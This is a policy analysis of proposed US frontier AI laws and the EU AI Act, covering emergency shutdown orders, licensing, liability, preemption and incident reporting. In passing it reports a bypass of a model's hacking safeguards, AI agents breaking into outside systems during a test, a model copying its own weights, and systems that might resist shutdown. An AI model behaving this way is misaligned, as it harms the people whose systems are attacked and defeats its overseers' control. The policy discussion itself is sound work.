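An order can shut a model down completely, apply only to particular users or purposes, or allow the model to run only with specified safeguards. It must state what would end the restrictions, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer that asks for their removal. Disobeying an order carries a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

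The bill lets the government use its emergency power when there is an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This definition does not require the harm itself to be present or impending. Read literally, a model that might foreseeably help with an attack in three years' time presents a risk today, so the word "imminent" adds almost nothing. A court would probably expect more urgency before the government uses an emergency power. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself is likely to occur soon.

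The bill also gives the Secretary an incentive not to publish methods for technical assessments. The Secretary must prepare an assessment before making the finding for a final order, but only if Commerce has published methods for doing so. The bill should require Commerce to publish the methods by a fixed date.

### Would section 8 have allowed the Fable 5 order?

If Lutnick had used section 8 on 12 June 2026, the deadlines would have been:

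| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Provisional order takes effect | 12 June |
| Last day to send Congress a copy | 15 June |
| Last day for Anthropic to request a hearing | 22 June |
| Last day for a decision, if Anthropic waited until 22 June to ask | 22 July |
| Provisional order lapses at the latest | 27 July |
| A final order issued on 26 July would lapse unless renewed | 24 October |

Anthropic would have received reasons, a description of the dangerous conduct, and the conditions for getting Fable 5 back online. In June, the government published neither its letter nor an explanation.

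Lutnick could plausibly have made the preliminary determination, assuming Anthropic used more than 10^26 operations to train Fable 5. The reported way around the model's safeguards opened up its full hacking abilities. That fits the bill's reference to help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available, although the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon". A single attack can also exceed the $1 billion threshold. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide, though the part that was lost business might not count as damage to property.

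Anthropic would have replied that other companies' models had the same weaknesses. The bill's exclusion for public information would not have helped Anthropic, because it disregards what other foundation models can do. A better defence would have been that Fable 5 would not "materially contribute" to an attack that criminals could carry out just as easily with a rival's product. To rebut this, the Secretary would have needed evidence that Fable 5 was more dangerous, or a reason for restricting only one company. A final order would therefore have depended on technical evidence that the public has never seen.

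The restriction itself would probably have been different under section 8. Commerce relied on export law and so targeted foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same method. Under section 8, Commerce could have suspended hacking-related uses until Anthropic repaired the safeguard, without affecting customers who used Fable 5 for legal research.

But section 8 would not have ended the secrecy. The Secretary has to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and a provisional order could have covered the actual restrictions, which lasted only 18 days. The bill also bars judges from reviewing a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional claims. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, there may never be a final order to challenge. A Secretary could therefore take a product off the market for more than six weeks without having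 to justify the decision to a judge. The bill does bar a second provisional order unless the facts have materially changed.

### The only federal route?

Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to block an order that relied on any other law for this purpose. This is one of the bill's most useful protections, because without it officials could avoid the emergency procedures by using a different statute.

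The clause covers only actions that rest wholly or substantially on imminent catastrophic risk. In June, Commerce cited rules on emerging technology and foreign military intelligence. It could cite them again and deny that catastrophic risk was the reason. A developer would then have to prove otherwise, perhaps without seeing the evidence. Congress could make the clause harder to evade by requiring a written statement of reasons whenever an official uses another law to take a frontier model out of general use.

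### Should a judge decide?

Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Baker Botts describes the trigger as a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would apparently fall outside that list. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design because it was the target of the June order.

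A judge has no department to defend or product to promote. Federal judges can also issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and in urgent cases without first hearing from the other side. This partly answers the usual objection that courts are slow and know little about AI, but judges may still struggle to assess technical evidence, especially when it is classified. A judge who has an afternoon to decide will probably defer to the government's experts, so judicial approval may offer less protection than it seems.

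As a compromise, Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge's approval within a week for the order to continue. American surveillance law has a similar rule. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise intelligence surveillance before a court approves it, but must apply to the court within seven days. Such a rule for models would let the government act in time while limiting a bad order to days instead of weeks.

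The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Department the power to stop a model, in consultation with Commerce and intelligence officials. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a range of responses, from slowing a model or limiting access to shutting it off. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to do each of these. They would also have to preserve evidence after an incident, including the model's weights.

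The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent duty to maintain controls and should include one. A regulator can choose a narrow restriction only if the developer can carry it out, and Anthropic said it could not do so in June.

The Kill Switch Act's coverage is less well designed. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Act applies only if training cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If "system" means a particular model, a new one would be exempt during its first months on the market, as Fable 5 would have been when Commerce restricted it three days after it went on sale.

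| Proposal | Who decides | When | Maximum civil penalty for defying an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Near-term risk from three listed causes | Unclear, because the draft is private |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | After a covered incident | $20 million a day |

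Support for letting the government stop models extends beyond safety campaigners. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for government authority to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

All of these powers work best while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Nobody can recall published copies, so the government would have to act before publication. Section 8 permits this because it covers a model's development and internal use as well as its release.

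### Orders for ordinary failures

Most problems that an assessor finds will not be emergencies. For example, a developer's monitoring of its internal agents might stop every weekend because nobody is on duty. That is a serious weakness, but it would hardly justify taking the model away from millions of customers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order another assessment but has no clear power to make the developer hire weekend staff.

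Trahan's revision would fill this gap by adding corrective orders, which let a regulator require a company to fix a specific problem by a set date while the company continues to operate. Bank supervisors regularly use similar orders. The revision's text has not been published, so it is not yet clear what an order could require or how a developer could appeal. The law should at least require written reasons, a deadline that reflects the danger, and a prompt hearing if the developer objects. Ignoring an order would itself bring penalties, which are hard to impose under the original bill.

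Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must always keep its authority to act, even if it eventually leaves most checking to approved private assessors. This is sensible because an assessor can recommend changes but has no public authority to compel them.

The SAFE AI Act outline from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office proposes civil penalties but has no statutory wording on enforcement to compare with section 8.

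### Registration, licences and charters

A company that needs a licence must show that it meets the conditions before it proceeds, and the regulator can refuse. But under an emergency order, a company may proceed until the government shows that it should stop.

The registration requirement in the FRONTIER Act is much weaker. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a yearly statement of its owners, offices and contacts, and pay a fee. The Under Secretary could not refuse registration on the grounds that a developer's models were unsafe. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year. The government would know whom to call in an emergency, but registration alone would not make anyone safer.

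Licensing once had industry support. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. Politics has since moved against licensing, as the June executive order showed with its clause against making it mandatory.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to go further than licensing individual models. Her National AI Charter Act is a framework from 1 October and not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out its main terms:

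- Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones, and every charter would need reapproval after 10 years.
- High-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release.
- Executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter, under penalty of perjury.
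- Each company would have an independent chief safety officer, and federal inspectors could trigger an emergency shutdown directly.

This plan addresses weaknesses in the milder bills. A charter applies to the whole company, so the government could exercise control before a product is released. An executive who risks prosecution for a false certificate has a strong reason to ask engineers difficult questions. Inspectors could stop a system without the company's cooperation. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, defends the idea by pointing out that the country already sets public conditions for entering banking, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power.

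Having Congress approve individual companies is the weakest part of the proposal. In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures often granted corporate charters one at a time, which invited bribery and favouritism. States gradually replaced this with general laws that let any company incorporate if it met the same conditions. AI developers could spend heavily on lobbying for a charter, or against a rival's. An expert agency applying published criteria would be safer than Congress.

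Jayapal's framework also covers much more than catastrophic risk. It would stop companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, and would require them to bargain with unions. There may be good arguments for these measures, but each measure adds opponents. The framework does not yet define "AI company", so it is hard to tell which businesses would need a charter.

Critics object to licensing in general because it can protect established companies. A large developer can afford years of paperwork, while a new competitor may run out of money. An exemption for small companies reduces this problem but also exempts small developers of dangerous models. Officials may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for a disaster they allowed but rarely notices a useful product they delayed. A government that can refuse licences can also use that power against its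 critics.

These objections are serious, but they apply less strongly to a licence that covers only the most dangerous activities. For example, Congress could require a licence only for training models above a high threshold with hacking safeguards switched off. Licensing is also easier to justify when the possible harm is larger and harder to reverse, because an order issued afterwards may come too late.

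### The case for a ban

That concern about timing is also the best argument for the bill from Sanders and Casar. An emergency order works only if somebody notices the danger and the developer can still turn the model off. Officials might not have 45 days if a system can resist shutdown. The bill's supporters can reasonably say that if nobody knows how to control such a system, the law should stop companies from building it rather than rely on testing it afterwards.

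Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Landes. The bill would restrict large systems until a federal review process was running. Developers would therefore have a reason to help the government set one up quickly, whereas under the other bills they would benefit from delay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", Common Dreams reports. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. That would leave the decision with a company that has billions of dollars at stake, which Sanders and Casar want to prevent.

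His point about other countries is harder to answer. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, and it could move dangerous work to places where American inspectors have no access. An international agreement would address this only with some way to check that other governments comply. The bill's definition of superintelligence is also too broad. A ban on training a system designed to evade shutdown would be narrower and easier to defend than one based on a long list of abilities.

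### Do fines matter to companies this large?

A developer that breaks the FRONTIER Act's ordinary rules could pay up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues. The effect would depend heavily on the company's size. The table compares the penalty for one violation with the revenue of three hypothetical developers. The two smaller ones have revenues at the thresholds for the bill's large and very large tiers.

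| Annual revenue | Average daily revenue | $1 million a day | $10 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16.7 million | $46,000 | 22 times revenue | 219 times revenue |
| $1.67 billion | $4.6 million | 22% of revenue | 2.2 times revenue |
| $50 billion | $137 million | 0.7% of revenue | 7.3% of revenue |

The maximum fine could ruin a young company within weeks while barely affecting the largest ones. Suppose a large developer releases a model 30 days early by not publishing a required report, and the model earns an extra $20 million a day. The developer gains $600 million in revenue and risks a $30 million fine.

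Several violations would increase the total penalty. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order compliance, and a large developer may worry more about that order than about the money. But the bill gives courts no guidance on setting a penalty below the maximum. Congress could set the maximum as a share of revenue, as the EU does, and tell courts to consider how dangerous the violation was and what the company gained from it.

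Some legislators also want to punish individuals. Crowell & Moring reports that Representative Khanna's planned bill would impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Such penalties could deter an executive who would treat a fine as a business cost. They could also punish a junior engineer for following orders, or discourage staff from reporting a mistake, if applied carelessly.

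### What could lawsuits add?

Under the FRONTIER Act, penalties go to the government rather than to victims, and the Act does not give victims their own right to sue a developer. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would create a legal claim against the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. Trahan's CLAIM Act would do something similar, according to Crowell & Moring.

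A company in Hugging Face's position might already sue for negligence, but it would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to meet it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also allows some private lawsuits, but it generally requires intentional access, and a developer can reply that nobody intended its agents to leave the test. A new right to sue would help most if victims did not have to prove intent. Congress would then have to decide whether developers pay only when they were careless or whenever their agents break in. The stricter rule is easier for victims to use and gives developers a reason to prevent accidents that no regulation anticipated, but it may also discourage them from running useful security tests.

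Liability can be much larger than a fine because the amount owed depends on the damage. Suppose a developer saves $20 million by leaving its agents unmonitored for 60 days, although it promised monitoring in its safety framework. The agents damage the systems of 200 companies, costing each an average of $5 million. The maximum penalty for that one violation would be $60 million, while full compensation would be $1 billion.

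The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harms as the backstop for a regulator that cannot block a release. It warns against a blanket "safe harbor", which would give immunity to companies that follow the rules. It also calls liability the hardest part of such a system to define. Causation is one difficulty, because a court may struggle to decide how much each developer contributed if a criminal combines three models with ordinary hacking tools. The Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve records would give victims better evidence.

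Lawsuits also come after the harm, and no developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe. A company with $20 billion in assets has little more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $50 billion one, because either would bankrupt it. The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a major accident, in return for a limit on their liability. Congress could require very large AI developers to do the same. Insurers would then risk their own money when they judged a developer's precautions, but their first prices would be largely guesswork because they would have no past catastrophes to learn from.

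## Should federal rules replace state laws?

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules, while a federal floor sets a minimum and lets states go further. If Congress gave developers 72 hours to report an accident, a state could require a report within 24 hours under a floor but not under a ceiling. Even if a federal statute doesn't mention state law, it prevails where a company cannot obey both or where the state rule obstructs the federal one.

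The FRONTIER Act would impose a ceiling on a few subjects, but Trahan now wants a floor.

### From the moratorium to the courts

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without replacing those laws with federal rules. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that supporters offered to cut the period to five years. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill.

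*Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that Trump continued to demand a single federal standard. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. It also barred states with onerous laws from some federal broadband money. The order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is invalid.

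In the main case so far, xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any court reached a decision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as invalid where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

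The White House has also pressured Republican legislators in Florida, Utah and other states, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). In February, the White House called a Utah bill on frontier developers "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but later died in the state Senate.

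The administration's recommendations to Congress in March were narrower than the 2025 moratorium. Lennett reported that they would preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keep zoning rules, rules on a state's own use of AI, and general laws that protect children and consumers. They would also override state laws on developers' liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Losing those liability laws could affect an injured person more than any rule on safety documents.

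### The three clauses

Section 121 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the June 2026 House discussion draft, would have barred any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, however small the model. It exempted general laws, as well as rules on what happens after a model is deployed. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

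Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, the bill now before the U.S. House of Representatives, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, regulate companies and people that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. But section 9 has no expiry date, so it would last until Congress changed it.

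Trahan's November revision changes this clause to let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal bill does, while overriding weaker ones. Only a summary of the revision is public, so the comparisons below assume that it keeps section 9's three areas.

### What does "specifically regulating" mean?

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase in the June draft, so courts would have no direct precedent to follow. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, places it between two familiar formulas. Some federal statutes use very broad wording and preempt any state law "relating to" a subject. The federal spam email law preempts only a state law that "expressly regulates" the subject, so a judge mainly has to read the state law's text.

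Bullock expects courts to ask what a state law does in practice. His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a federal law that stopped states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of certain pig meat because it objected to how slaughterhouses handled the animals. The Court struck down the ban because it regulated slaughterhouses in practice, even though it was written as a rule about sales.

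A chatbot law could fail in the same way. Suppose a state forbids companies from operating chatbots that encourage self-harm. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, the law regulates deployment and probably survives. If filters don't work well enough and the company has to retrain the model, a court could decide that the law regulates development. The law's validity would then depend on how well filters work, which may change from year to year.

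On this reading, the June draft would preempt much more than frontier safety laws. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly preempt a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft had no child-safety rules to replace that law.

### Four state laws under the three clauses

The table shows how each clause would apply to California's SB 53, California's AB 2013 (which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data), Idaho's child-safety law for chatbots, and the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315.

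| State law | June draft | FRONTIER Act | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly barred | Main duties barred | Stricter parts survive |
| AB 2013 | Almost certainly barred | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Idaho's chatbot law | Uncertain | Survives | Survives |
| Illinois's audit duty | Probably barred | Barred | Survives where it is stricter |

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the June draft would not override the state frontier laws. That is hard to reconcile with the text. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt all three, and Trahan's office said it would federalize them, according to Saxena. California's best argument for SB 53 would have been that reporting an accident with a released model is a post-deployment activity, which the draft left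 to the states.

The main uncertainty in the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is the meaning of "new". It could cover any duty beyond those in the federal bill, or only duties that a state adopts after the bill becomes law. The second reading would leave California's SB 53 in force. The summary from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts as the clause's targets, but some judges give little weight to a sponsor's summary. Deleting "new" would remove the ambiguity.

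If federal rules set a floor, a court would have to decide whether to compare state and federal law as a whole or provision by provision. SB 53's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is weaker than the federal 72-hour deadline, but its rule against misleading statements is broader than the federal one. Comparing provision by provision would keep the stronger rule on each point, but companies would have to follow a mixture of the two laws.

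Trahan's office confirmed that the June draft would preempt AB 2013. The training data summary that the law requires describes how a developer trained its model, which is the core of development, although California could have argued that the developer publishes it when releasing a system. The FRONTIER Act covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk, and a general list of data sources does not. xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013 would continue under either version, because a company can challenge a state law on grounds other than preemption.

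**Idaho's chatbot law.** The FRONTIER Act expressly protects state laws that shield minors from harm by AI systems, but a similar law for adults would have less protection. The bill bars states from requiring developers to report "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and it does not limit that phrase to catastrophic risk. If a state required developers to report suicides linked to their chatbots, the bill could therefore block the requirement for adult victims but not for children. The sponsors probably did not intend this, and could prevent it by adding the word "catastrophic".

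The FRONTIER Act would replace Illinois's audit requirement with a yearly federal audit, but it adds an AI spending test that Illinois does not have. A developer that meets Illinois's revenue test but spends too little to count as "large" under the federal bill would not have to be audited. Trahan's proposal would make federal rules a floor, so Illinois's requirement would still apply to that company.

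### Gaps in section 9

Section 9 would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties would start later. If the president signed the bill on 1 July 2027, from that day California could no longer require a safety framework, but the first federal frameworks and audits would not be due until July 2028. Congress could avoid this gap by displacing state law on each subject only when the matching federal duty begins.

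The clause also leaves states some powers its sponsors may not have meant to leave. It covers disclosure, audits and reporting, but not requirements to take precautions. Read literally, it would stop California from making a developer describe how it protects model weights, but not from setting a minimum level of protection. California could arguably also require monitoring of models during training, as OpenAI has asked it to do, as long as it did not make developers report what they found.

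Developers would argue that strict state precautions obstruct the federal scheme, because the Under Secretary of Commerce is supposed to set minimum requirements for frameworks. A court might agree, especially if a state demanded something that federal regulators had considered and rejected. The June draft would have left less doubt, because a duty to monitor training clearly regulates development.

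States might also cover developers that the federal bill misses. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so a state could argue that the bill does not preempt its disclosure rules for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such a law would be aimed at developers like Birch, the invented laboratory whose efficient model is as good at hacking as its biggest rival's.

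### What could state attorneys general still do?

The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general who opt in enforce the federal rules, even in states that have never passed a frontier AI law. They would normally have to send the U.S. Attorney General notice and a copy of the complaint before suing, and the U.S. Attorney General could then join the case and appeal.

States could also keep using general state law. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, neither of which targets AI developers. Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act protect such laws. California's unfair competition claim would be harder to pursue if it relied on a breach of SB 53, because the federal bill would stop the state from enforcing most of that statute.

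Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November, so more states may be willing to use these powers when the Trump administration is not. But state officials could enforce only the federal duties that exist, so they could not strengthen the rules for frameworks if the Under Secretary wrote weak ones.

### How much do differing state laws cost?

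The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions and does not measure what companies spend on compliance.

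It is especially unhelpful for judging frontier laws, because it concerns state AI laws of every kind. The requirements in California, New York and Illinois are similar enough that a developer can write one framework to New York's more detailed standard and use it in all three states. The developer can meet both reporting deadlines by sending every report within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The extra work is mainly separate filings, legal advice on small differences in wording, and Illinois's audit.

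If complying with each state's law cost a developer $500,000 a year, the three states' laws would cost it $1.5 million a year, and similar laws in all fifty states would cost $25 million. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year, but 5% for one at the states' $500 million threshold. The costs would grow faster if states stopped copying each other. Two states might require different tests for the same danger, or one might require a developer to publish details that another requires it to keep secret.

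*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the CCIA's chief executive, described a conflict of this kind at a debate on 1 December. Some online-safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they may keep to do so. He also warned that small businesses may withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. Both problems are good reasons for uniform rules on consumer services, but weaker reasons for preempting state frontier AI laws, which cover only a few companies and are largely consistent.

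### The case for a single national rule

A developer trains one model and sells it in every state, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for the whole country. People in Ohio then live under choices made by legislators they cannot vote out. Dean Ball argues in a draft statute that state rules on how developers design, train, test and release models burden interstate commerce, but that states can still regulate how people use AI.

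This argument is better put to Congress than to a court. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork sales, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. A state law can therefore have large effects in other states and still be constitutional, but Congress has the power to decide that those effects are too large.

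National security gives Congress a stronger reason to act. State regulators cannot see classified information about weapons and have no intelligence agency to warn them about spies who want to steal model weights. Even Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote the bill that the White House opposed, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. The FRONTIER Act divides responsibility similarly, but its section 9 would bar much of the frontier bill that Fiefia plans to reintroduce.

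### The case for letting states go further

The federal bill copies much of its text from California, which supports letting states experiment. States have also moved faster than Congress, with three enacting frontier AI laws before any federal bill on the subject reached a vote in either chamber.

Speed will matter more if AI keeps changing quickly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at the December debate, criticising the three-year freeze in the June draft. The FRONTIER Act's ceiling would last longer. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer and stricter rules politically easier. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's freeze and predicting that technology companies would use the clause to challenge a wide range of state measures in court.

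A ceiling is also risky if the federal government doesn't enforce its own rules. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and argued that states have protected people while Congress stalled. His worry applies to the FRONTIER Act, which gives the new regulator no budget. If the office never wrote its rules or licensed an assessor, section 9 would still stop states from filling the gap.

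Bullock would accept Congress replacing state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reporting with strong federal rules on the same subjects. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this than the June draft did. To make the trade fair, Congress could let the federal ceiling on state rules lapse for any subject where the Under Secretary misses a deadline by more than, say, six months. The administration would then lose the uniform national rule if it neglected the work.

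Trahan's floor protects against weak enforcement without such a device, but it offers developers little in return. They would have to meet the federal minimum anyway, so displacing weaker state laws would save them only some duplicate paperwork. The floor also raises the question of who decides which law is "more protective". If a state required developers to publish every incident report immediately, the public would learn more, but so might an attacker looking for a weakness the developer had not yet repaired.

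Congress could combine the two approaches by barring states from adding to federal paperwork while letting them require stronger precautions than the federal rules do, such as tighter weight security or better monitoring. Developers would file one framework and one set of incident reports with Commerce, in a single format, and states would receive copies, as the FRONTIER Act already allows. Companies would avoid most of the duplication they complain about, and states could respond to dangers that the federal government had ignored.

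## How do the European Union's obligations compare?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, already requires American companies that offer a frontier model in Europe to test it, secure it and report incidents, whatever Congress decides. The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026.

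### Two levels of duty

The lower level covers every general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025). This compute threshold is a thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's.

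Developers at this level must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). These duties have little to do with catastrophic risk. The training-data summary resembles the one California's AB 2013 requires. Free open-source models are exempt from some of the duties, but the exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk" (CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*).

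For those models, Article 55, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, adds four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attacks meant to expose its weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development;
- track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

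The EU's cybersecurity duty goes further than the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rule because Article 55 requires the protection itself to be adequate, although it doesn't define "adequate."

Like the American bill, the Commission's list of systemic risks covers weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act also sets no minimum number of casualties, so a model that deceived millions of voters could fall under the European rules even if no one died.

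### Which models carry systemic risk?

The legal test is whether a model has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, as the European Commission's *Article 51* states. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American bill.

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure. A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the test, or after the developer learns that it will. A company that plans a very large training run may therefore have to give notice before the run starts. A developer can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. The maker of a huge video generator with little ability to reason might try this. If the evidence doesn't persuade the Commission, the extra duties apply.

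The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria include the model's capabilities, its size and how many people use it. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

Unlike the Under Secretary in the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the compute threshold as well as raise it. The European Parliament and the EU's member governments can each block such a change, which makes it harder for the Commission to extend its own reach. Congress could copy this arrangement if members worry about letting an agency lower the threshold.

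Under the EU's rules, a company that modifies someone else's model can also become the provider of a new model. This generally happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025). If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

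Birch, the invented developer whose efficient model took 4 × 10^25 operations, falls under the European presumption but not the American bill. Cedar, also invented, fine-tuned a model of 2 × 10^26 operations on virology, using only 10^23 of its own. It would have needed almost 670 times as much compute to reach a third of the original. The one-third rule therefore clearly leaves Cedar out, whereas its status under the American bill is unclear. That is the wrong result for a company whose small change made a model dangerous. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the guidelines leave room for case-by-case judgement.

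### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short and leaves unclear what counts as a proper evaluation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains this. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to the World Internet Conference (2025). They included Yoshua Bengio, who also led the *International AI Safety Report*. Companies, academics and campaigners commented on the drafts.

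The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only developers of models with systemic risk need the safety chapter, which is available through the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. It asks them to work through these steps:

1. Write a safety framework, give it to the AI Office and review it at least once a year.
2. Identify the systemic risks of each model. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.
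3. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. The developer generally has to bring in independent evaluators as well as using its own staff.
4. Compare the results with risk levels set in advance, leaving a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
5. Put safeguards on the model and protect its weights against named kinds of attacker, including insiders.
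6. Send the AI Office a report on the model by the time of its release, explaining why the developer considers the risk acceptable.
7. Monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

The Code also sets deadlines in days for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, so the five-day limit would have run out on 25 July, two days later than under the FRONTIER Act. The Code expressly counts a model copying out its own weights as a cybersecurity breach, while the American bill leaves this to interpretation.

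Both the Code and the FRONTIER Act let developers choose their own risk levels. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the reasoning behind each release decision and can challenge it, while the Act leaves most of that judgement to an assessor the developer hires.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, and no large Chinese developer is listed.

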